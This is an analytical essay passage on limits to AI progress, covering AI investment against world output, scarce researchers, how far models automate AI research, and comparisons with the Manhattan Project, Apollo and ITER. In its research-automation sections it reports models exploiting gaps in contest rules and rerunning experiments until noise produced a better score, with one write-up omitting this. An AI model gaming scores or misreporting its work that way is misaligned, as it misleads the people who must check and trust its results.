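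In October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed that it would invest up to $205 billion that year, but its advertising revenue had grown more slowly than in any of the previous four quarters. Its shares then lost almost $500 billion in value, InternetUA reports. Amazon's and Meta's shares also fell, although demand for cloud computing was strong, with revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, up 48% over the year. Investors had not turned against AI as a whole, since three weeks later they paid Anthropic and its selling shareholders $93.5 billion for shares. They seem to have worried more about whether the big technology companies' older businesses could keep funding AI investment.

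The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* cites the technology crash after 2000, a catastrophe for American business investment and jobs, as a precedent for what could follow if the largest companies lose money on AI and cut back. Today, long contracts would limit the initial drop in spending. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which it cannot drop simply because its share price falls. Companies would stop placing new orders first, and that alone would slow the growth in AI developers' computing power, which depends on rising orders.

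### Running out of GDP

AI spending cannot grow faster than the world economy for ever, even if investors never lose confidence. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $6 trillion. The big four's planned $730 billion for 2026 is about 0.6%, so it would have to grow a little more than eightfold to reach 5%. That is slightly more than three doublings, or slightly less than two triplings. The table shows the dates if world output stayed at its present level.

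| Growth in spending each year | Spending in 2028 | Year it reaches about 5% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37-fold (the rise Fitzgerald expects in 2027) | $1.4 trillion | 2033 |
| 1.7-fold (the average since 2024) | $2.1 trillion | 2030 |
| Doubling | $2.9 trillion | 2029 |
| Tripling | $6.6 trillion | 2028 |

These dates don't depend much on the starting figure. If the true worldwide total were twice as large, spending that doubles every year would reach 5% one year sooner. The 5% limit is arbitrary, but raising it to 10% would allow only one more doubling.

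Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that growth in AI investment may "run out of GDP". Investment can grow faster than the economy only while its share of the economy is rising. Once that share stops rising, investment grows only as fast as the economy, at a few per cent a year. Companies would still spend trillions of dollars, but the rapid growth in spending that has supplied much of the growth in computing power would end. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, also list capital and wider economic growth as possible limits on future computing power.

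AI spending may level off well before it reaches 5% of world output, or $6 trillion a year. Investors who put in that much every year would eventually need to get at least as much back each year, and that money would have to come from customers buying AI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the big four are investing now.

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, who expects the American buildout to cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63% of US output, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. If the big four kept increasing their budgets 1.7-fold a year, they would spend more than $10.3 trillion by the end of 2030. So even this projection implies that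 growth will slow sharply within a few years.

Economists have made this kind of argument before, and spending has since risen faster than some of them expected. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) wrote that the world's AI hardware costs could exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. The big four may spend that much in 2027 alone. Bruegel also extended the growth in training costs to 2035 and got nearly $6 trillion for a single model, which it called not very plausible (reprinted in World Commerce Review, *The tension between AI and productivity*). The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that the trend must break sometime before 2035.

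### Could AI raise the limit?

If AI made the economy grow much faster, 5% of world output would be a larger sum each year. Some people in the industry expect such growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. But if AI spending doubled every year, it would still reach 5% of output unless output also doubled every year. It would get there in a little under four years if output grew by 15% a year, and in about five if output grew by 30%, instead of three.

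Growth that fast is unlikely to arrive in time. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but expect the economy to respond with long and variable delays. They consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years and anything above 10% extremely unlikely. At 5%, the date in the doubling case moves by about three months. The reply is much stronger over several decades, because even 5% growth compounds to a large increase.

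Cheaper chips help more, because they let computing power grow even when spending does not. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the big four's budgets grew about 1.7-fold. Each dollar therefore bought nearly 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. This is a rough estimate, because other companies also buy chips and the budgets also cover buildings. If that improvement continued after spending growth slowed to 5% a year, the computing power sold would still grow by about half each year, doubling about every twenty months, compared with every nine months now.

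## Are skilled researchers scarce, and can AI replace them?

AI companies can use money to hire researchers as well as to buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year over the same period, so if its staff grew as fast as the other companies', its computing power per employee rose by at least a third every year and may have doubled. Not all of these employees do research, but companies that can grow this fast do not lack applicants.

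AI companies are short of particular people. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few people in senior roles had such offers. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. At the March 2026 price, $250 million would rent about 3,000 H100 chips for four years, less than 0.2% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A leading company can afford a few such salaries. But such hires, like Google's $2.7 billion deal for Noam Shazeer, mostly move experts between companies without adding to their number.

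Experience with the largest training runs is probably the hardest kind to find. Only a handful of companies do such runs, and each run takes three months, so one person could take part in at most four a year. Universities can't teach this work because they have far too few chips for runs of that size. Newcomers have to learn it inside one of the companies, from people who are busy with the next run.

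Immigration rules also limit hiring. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers who worked in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The fee is about the yearly rent of five H100s, and it is a much bigger obstacle for a start-up than for OpenAI. The largest companies can also hire people abroad, and several have research offices in London or Zurich.

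### More researchers or better ones

Doubling a research team does not double its output. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form,

rate of improvement = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* is the algorithmic efficiency reached so far. The exponent λ measures the return to having more people at work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make improvements twice as fast. If it were 0.6, an invented figure, they would make them only 1.5 times as fast, and the company would need more than three times the staff to double its pace. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder to find, which slows a team of any size.

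There are several reasons to expect λ to be below 1. Two teams may test the same idea without knowing it. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 45 to 190. Experienced staff have to spend time training new recruits, and a larger team has to share the same chips unless the company buys more.

Better researchers may speed up AI progress far more than additional ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked eight AI researchers to compare an imaginary company where every researcher is as good as the median employee with one where every researcher is as good as the top employee. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast at the second company, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the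 speed of progress scales with the number of researchers raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, the first company would need about twenty times as many people to match the second.

Eight guesses are thin evidence. The comparison also overstates what a real company could gain, because real companies already employ their best people and let them direct others. But the answer is consistent with the salaries, and it shows why a model's skill as a researcher matters so much. With enough inference compute, a company could run a thousand copies of a model as good as its best scientist. A model only as good as the median employee would just add to the headcount, which brings diminishing returns.

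### Writing code

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) correctly expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much value it adds, but Claude can also do harder work than before. Anthropic sorts its employees' coding sessions by difficulty and counts a session as a success if Claude did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, though another copy of Claude did the scoring, which may have inflated the result. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to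 the cluster and little else, and it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The same work would normally take two or three days.

Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. Claude also checks proposed code changes for errors. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, claude.ai. It would have missed the rest, which is one reason people still review code.

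### Running experiments

Models can already beat skilled people when an experiment has a fixed score to improve. Claude averaged a 52-fold speed-up on an Anthropic test where a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

The April project on AI safety mentioned earlier was more open-ended. It tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times the working hours the two people had. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

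A higher score may come from a new idea or from careful tuning. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares examples of both. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, human researchers invented Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's parameters, which cut the training time by 21%. In another contest, an AI system sped up a piece of code from the protein-prediction program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task called the system's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

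Newer models seem able to find new improvements as well as tune existing methods. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best known solution, so they sped up an older one, mostly by shortening its training schedule. Claude Fable found new improvements to the best solution, though it also exploited gaps in the rules.

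OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. R&D World reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI's staff have post-trained small models many times, so the task is a better test of whether a model can run a known process than of whether it can invent something new.

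Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced a post-training method where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, to invent a method that would beat the same strong starting point. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

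Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore that Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The budget was small compared with the 51,000 GPU-hours of the LinMix project, so the models may have been short of experiments as well as ideas. But when they stopped making progress, both models wasted some of that budget rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results.

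GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the study and showed signs of having memorised the human paper, but neither matched its result. Astra partly rebuilt the published method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. The models' skill at running experiments is therefore less complete than the contests suggest. They do very well when each attempt quickly returns a clear score, but less well when a correct idea takes sustained work to show any benefit.

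### Choosing what to try

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the company used its own models to rate who had led it. The share is far below the 90% figure for code because leading a project also means deciding what to do next.

Anthropic tested how well Claude models make such decisions, using records of real research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

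The test behind the 64% figure used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it does not show that Claude has better research judgement than they do. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestions for more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researchers' choices were as poor as those in the first set. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative because it compares models on the same moments. A company could already benefit from asking Claude for a second opinion, provided its researchers can tell good advice from bad.

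Choosing a whole project is harder than choosing the next step. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how models choose projects by giving them the scientific literature up to 2025, asking them to propose research, and comparing their proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

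Comparing proposals with later papers could penalise a model for having a good idea that nobody else had, so experts in the study also rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored worst, so the models did not seem to be finding opportunities that people had missed.

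In another test, models choose between research proposals instead of writing them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair they preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. The test includes only pairs for which they had a strong preference. An experienced researcher would agree with the final choice an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

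With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models; two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 could not search the web. The labels record experts' preferences, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked. Still, models that have improved greatly at coding and mathematics have not shown similar improvement on this test.

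### Judging results

A researcher must also decide what a result means, and whether a failed experiment rules out the idea or was only a poor test of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were bad at this. The study gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is facing data unlike its training data.

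An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate credit for GPU experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

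The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Kirgis et al. had polled eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not solve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them.

The agents then dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Neither agent used even half of its model credit. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper on tables, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail and made "a huge leap" in concluding that no useful signal existed.

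Criticism did not lead the agents to change direction. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One pointed out, for example, that the persona agent had hand-picked the traits it tested. But the reviewers put serious faults in long lists with minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds of revision.

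The AI reviewers may therefore be better at spotting a bad paper than the agents are at writing a good one. Developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures. But both models have since been overtaken, and the group plans to test newer ones.

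Owen and Bye found a different failure of judgement, in which agents kept rerunning experiments in search of a lucky score. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, by contrast, gave up their most marketable claims and reported negative results. In both studies, a person had to read the work closely to find out how good it was.

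People also still have to check the newest models' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by Epoch AI's standards for its staff. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, and neither met the standard for an employee.

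### The work left for people

These results measure different parts of research, so they conflict less than they seem to. Models now write most of the code and run most kinds of experiment, and they can improve almost anything that has a quick and reliable score. People still decide which problems matter, which ideas are worth trying again and which results to believe. A company can let Claude lead a quarter of its research even though agents fail at whole papers, because it can give Claude the projects with clear goals and leave the rest to its staff.

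How much this limits AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that very little does. It says ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* begins to address this question by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far AI has automated each one. The ratings are the group's own judgement, and a list of tasks cannot measure how much each contributes to a better model.

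Anthropic also argues that research would speed up even if Claude never developed good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else. Each researcher could then direct twenty times as many projects, given enough chips to run them. But if checking the AI's results took another 20% of the time a project used to need, each researcher could direct only four times as many. Honest, readable reports from the models would make checking faster, so they could increase output as much as better ideas would.

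The need for human judgement may not last. Anthropic thinks that research taste could be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Its next-step test supports this view, while the November rerun of TASTE counts against it. Judgement is also harder to train than coding, because a program can check code in seconds, whereas testing a research direction may take months and thousands of GPU-hours. Until models acquire good judgement, the people who have the best judgement will become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, since each of their decisions will direct more chips and more agents.

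## How long did past large science projects take?

Governments have several times tried to solve a technical problem faster by giving it far more money and people than research normally gets. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in less than four years. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, will take about 28 years from its founding treaty to the start of research, even if it keeps to its latest schedule.

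The table compares these two with three others. Apollo put people on the Moon, the Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring tunnel at CERN, near Geneva. The costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Manhattan Project's peak staff figure comes from historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which took it from a once-secret personnel report. The LHC and ITER costs come from Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020).

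| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project | LHC | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or start | January 1942, made final in December | 1961 | 1990 | December 1994 | Treaty of November 2006 |
| Result | Bomb test, July 1945 | Moon landing, July 1969 | Finished sequence, April 2003 | First beam, September 2008 | Research due in 2034 |
| Time taken | 3.5 years | 8 years | 13 years | 14 years | 28 years |
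| Earlier target | 1944 | End of 1969 | 2005 | 2005 | 2025, for a brief first test |
| Cost | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | About $4.8 billion to build | Nearly $2 billion a year |
| Peak share of US output | 0.4% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Many countries paid | Many countries pay |
| People | 125,310 at peak | About 400,000 at peak | About 2,800 researchers in all | About 2,500 CERN staff, plus visiting scientists | About 1,000 direct staff, plus contractors |
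| Step that set the pace | Making bomb material | Flight tests | Reading DNA | Magnets | Assembling the reactor vessel |

The two fastest projects took the largest share of national output, but money doesn't fully explain their speed. Between 1975 and 1980 the US government spent about $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on new energy technology. That matched Apollo's yearly average, yet most people consider the energy programme less successful. Apollo had one clear goal and the government as its only customer, while the energy programme had to reduce dependence on any single fuel, protect the environment and produce technology that private companies could sell.

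### Several routes at once

The Manhattan Project started building before anyone knew which method would work. In October 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

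A bomb could use uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor. Groves paid for both, and for two ways of separating uranium. The laboratory at Los Alamos also worked on both a "gun" design, which fired one piece of material into another, and an "implosion" design, which used explosives to squeeze a core from all sides.

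By the spring of 1944 neither uranium plant was enriching its product enough for a bomb. Then the first plutonium from a reactor proved to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so the gun design, which would work with uranium, would go off too early and fizzle with plutonium. The project recovered because a small group had been working on implosion as a backup. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the whole laboratory around that design in two weeks. For uranium, Groves added a third separation method and fed the output of each plant into the next, which worked better than treating the methods as competitors.

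Trying several methods in parallel raises the chance that at least one works in time, but each extra attempt adds less than the last and costs about as much. Suppose each method has a 40% chance of working in time (an invented figure) and the methods fail independently. The chance that at least one works is 40% with one attempt, 64% with two, 78% with three, 87% with four and 92% with five. Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found in early studies of military research that the benefit of adding another attempt falls quickly after three or four.

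The Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times the early estimate of $148 million. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, accepted the extra cost because, in his words, "Time was more important than money".

### Steps that must wait for each other

Money speeds up a project much less when one step needs the result of another. The Manhattan Project could not test a bomb core until a plant had made the material, and the plant could not run until it was built. Leslie Groves, the project's director, saved time by overlapping these steps. The project skipped pilot plants and designed full-size factories while the research behind them was still going on.

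Even with top wartime priority, the Manhattan Project took 22 months to reach its peak workforce. About 20% of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left every month, and the project had to hire roughly 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Spending also took time to grow, rising from $16 million in 1942 to $345 million in 1943 and $939 million in 1944, according to figures from the official history that a reader posted below Wellerstein's article.

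Apollo also overlapped some steps. NASA had planned to test the stages of its Saturn V rocket one at a time, but it flew all three together on the rocket's first launch in 1967. Crewed flights still had to follow in order, because each tested something the next relied on. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts and delayed the first crewed flight until October 1968.

CERN could not install the LHC until an older accelerator in the same tunnel shut down in 2000. Nine days after the first beam in 2008, a faulty connection between magnets caused a large helium leak. Nobody could have found out that the connection would fail without running the machine, and repairs took more than a year.

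ITER has the longest chain of such steps. According to ITER (2025), its critical path, the chain that sets the earliest possible finishing date, runs through the assembly and installation of the sector modules. These are the nine large segments of the reactor vessel, which workers lower into place one after another. Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, blames the delays on late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans, few of which are shortages of money.

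ITER's delay is smaller than the dates in the table suggest. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2016 plan aimed for a brief, low-energy test in 2025 followed by years of further assembly, while the new plan starts with real research on a more complete machine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the early test would have meant running a machine with known defects. The start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power, is a better measure of the delay, and it has slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039.

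### When a better method arrives

The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished two years early. Its first sequencing machines were slow, and the plan counted on better ones. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would use new automated machines to sequence the genome in three years. The public project bought similar machines and moved its own target date forward. Its coverage of the genome then rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months.

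Later methods were faster still. In 2008 scientists published the genome of James Watson, which new machines had read in two months at about a hundredth of the cost of the older method. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Watson's team had the finished human sequence as a guide. But anyone who judged the Human Genome Project in 1997 by how much DNA it had read so far would have badly underestimated its speed.

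AI research also depends on this kind of gain. For example, the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold. ITER has not benefited in this way, because a better reactor design would take just as many years to manufacture and assemble.

### The AI build-out beside the five projects

AI already takes a larger share of the US economy than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that investment in AI data centres, chips and networking was about 0.8% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice the peak share of either project. The share is still rising, and *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the big cloud companies' total investment, including non-AI spending, to be about 3% of US output every year from 2027 to 2029. The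 telecommunications boom peaked at 1.2% in 2000.

These totals cover a whole industry, and much of the money pays for serving customers. A single company's research spending is a fairer comparison. The Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo*. It spent 43% of that, or about $15 billion, in 1944, its peak year. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, a faster rate than the Manhattan Project's in 1944. But the American economy is now much larger, so this is only about 0.06% of output.

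The Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people, but Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand at most. Nearly everyone else built or ran factories. The leading AI developers employ thousands of people and buy that kind of work from chip makers, construction firms and power companies, so their staff numbers exclude the workers who do it.

The Abilene data centre took 29 months to build, about as long as the Manhattan Project, which took 31 months from President Roosevelt's final approval to the first bomb test. Data centres go up quickly because builders repeat a known design, as they did eight times at Abilene. The Manhattan Project also did this once, when it built its third uranium plant as 21 copies of a Navy experiment. The contractor had 90 days to build the plant.

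### The argument that AI needs decades

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* uses the slow pace of large projects to argue against rapid change from AI. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted data centres drawing 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, followed by robots that build more robots. The essay accepts that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but argues that the physical build-out would need new mines, factories, permits and workers, and that the robot revolution will take "decades at best". As evidence, it notes that CERN spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider.

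CERN is a poor guide to data centres, because a new collider needs the agreement of many governments, while one company can start a data centre with a local permit. The actual trend falls between the two predictions. If the record for a single site, now about one gigawatt, keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2028, 28 at the end of 2030 and 100 in the middle of 2032. Spending limits may well slow this growth before then. Data centres are also a poor guide to how fast anyone could build the robots.

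*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that AI might go from human level to far beyond it within days or hours. It argues that no scientific or engineering project has ever moved so fast, and that the computers, power supplies and factories a superintelligence would need to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else would probably take "many years or even decades" to build. This is a good argument against a change within days, but a much weaker one against a change over three years, which is about how long the Manhattan Project took. A reader also objected that the conclusion depends on which historical cases you choose, since AI systems for narrow tasks have often gone from worse than people to better in a short time.

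Donovan (2025), a long-time supporter of fusion, warns in *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* that the AI industry is making the same promises he has heard about fusion. In both fields, he writes, enthusiasts often claim that the next stage can go ahead without solving the hardest problems. The parallel is weaker commercially, because no fusion reactor has ever sold electricity, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter.

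### The argument for a crash programme

Other writers draw the opposite lesson. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation and argues that private laboratories are too exposed to Chinese spying. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would be asking for such a project by around 2026 or 2027. Both works focus at least as much on security as on speed.

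In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much faster a national project could go. They assumed that the government would pool privately owned chips and spend $244 billion a year for three years. That annual spending is 0.8% of US output, the same share as NASA's entire budget, including Apollo, at its peak.

In their calculation, about 80% of the money buys hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, so three years of spending buys hardware worth about $780 billion at first-year prices. An H100 performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it costs. Less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, and a real training run achieves about 40% of the maximum. A 100-day run would therefore perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

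A second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, assumed that the project controlled nearly all American AI chips. It would then have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho chose 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and 500 times that of the largest model at the time. They thought this would put training runs about two years ahead of schedule. Halving the budget to Apollo's own share would halve the first estimate, but training compute has grown so fast that the delay would be only about five months.

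The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expected the government to avoid this delay by using gas plants already planned for 2027 and by invoking emergency powers to put the project's orders first.

Private companies have since reached much of this scale without a national project. AI investment is already 0.8% of US output. Nvidia's expected 2026 sales plus all chips sold earlier come to about 43 million H100-equivalents. If the five biggest American cloud companies have kept their 71% share, they now own about 30 million, a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date. A government could therefore gain more by combining existing chips than by buying new ones. Berg and Ho estimated combining them would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year's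 growth.

They also warned that some steps must still happen in sequence, because developers test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run. A 500-fold increase is nearly three tenfold increases. If each of these needed its own three-month run, the last run would finish at least nine months after the first began, however many chips were available.

### Is AI research ready for more money?

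A crash programme also needs a problem that many people can work on at once, a property Levin and Maas call "surface area". They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts such as separating uranium or shaping explosives. Once a field has divided its problem this way, it is on what they call a "runway", and money can greatly speed it up.

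It is easy to misjudge when a field has reached that point. The US military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, pursuing something like AGI long before anyone knew how to build it. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached that point, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. That reason no longer holds, but heavy investment shows only that investors believe in the plan.

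The historians and philosophers of science Martin and Halina make a related objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that physicists had done the hard science before 1942 and that the bomb was a clear engineering problem, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence or agrees on how to recognise AGI. But they make the bomb project sound more predictable than it was. Its scientists knew the basic principles of fission, but they didn't know how much fissile material they needed, and they were wrong about how plutonium would behave. AI developers are in a partly similar position, because they can't explain why their models work as well as they do, but they can measure whether a new one is better. They can therefore divide much of their work easily among many teams, but the open-ended part, which AI agents still do badly, is harder to divide.

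AI research has some advantages that the earlier projects lacked. A small experiment can take minutes and a final training run takes months, while CERN waited fourteen years for its first beam. Copying a trained AI system also costs almost nothing. The Manhattan Project needed 22 months to build up its workforce, but a company that has trained one good AI researcher can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough chips.

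AI companies can also sell early, weaker versions of their technology. An atomic bomb that almost works is useless, and the Manhattan Project had no working bomb until July 1945. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that worse versions of a technology usually come first, and that nuclear weapons are perhaps the best exception. AI has followed the usual pattern, and each generation of models has brought in money for the next. This makes AI less dependent on politics than Apollo was. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy programme all lost their funding almost as quickly as they had gained it.

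None of these advantages makes a chip factory or a power plant faster to build. A government that launched a crash programme now could put existing chips under one management within months, but it would wait more than a year for its first new data centre and longer for new chip factories. Until then, its researchers would have to make better use of existing chips.

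## Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

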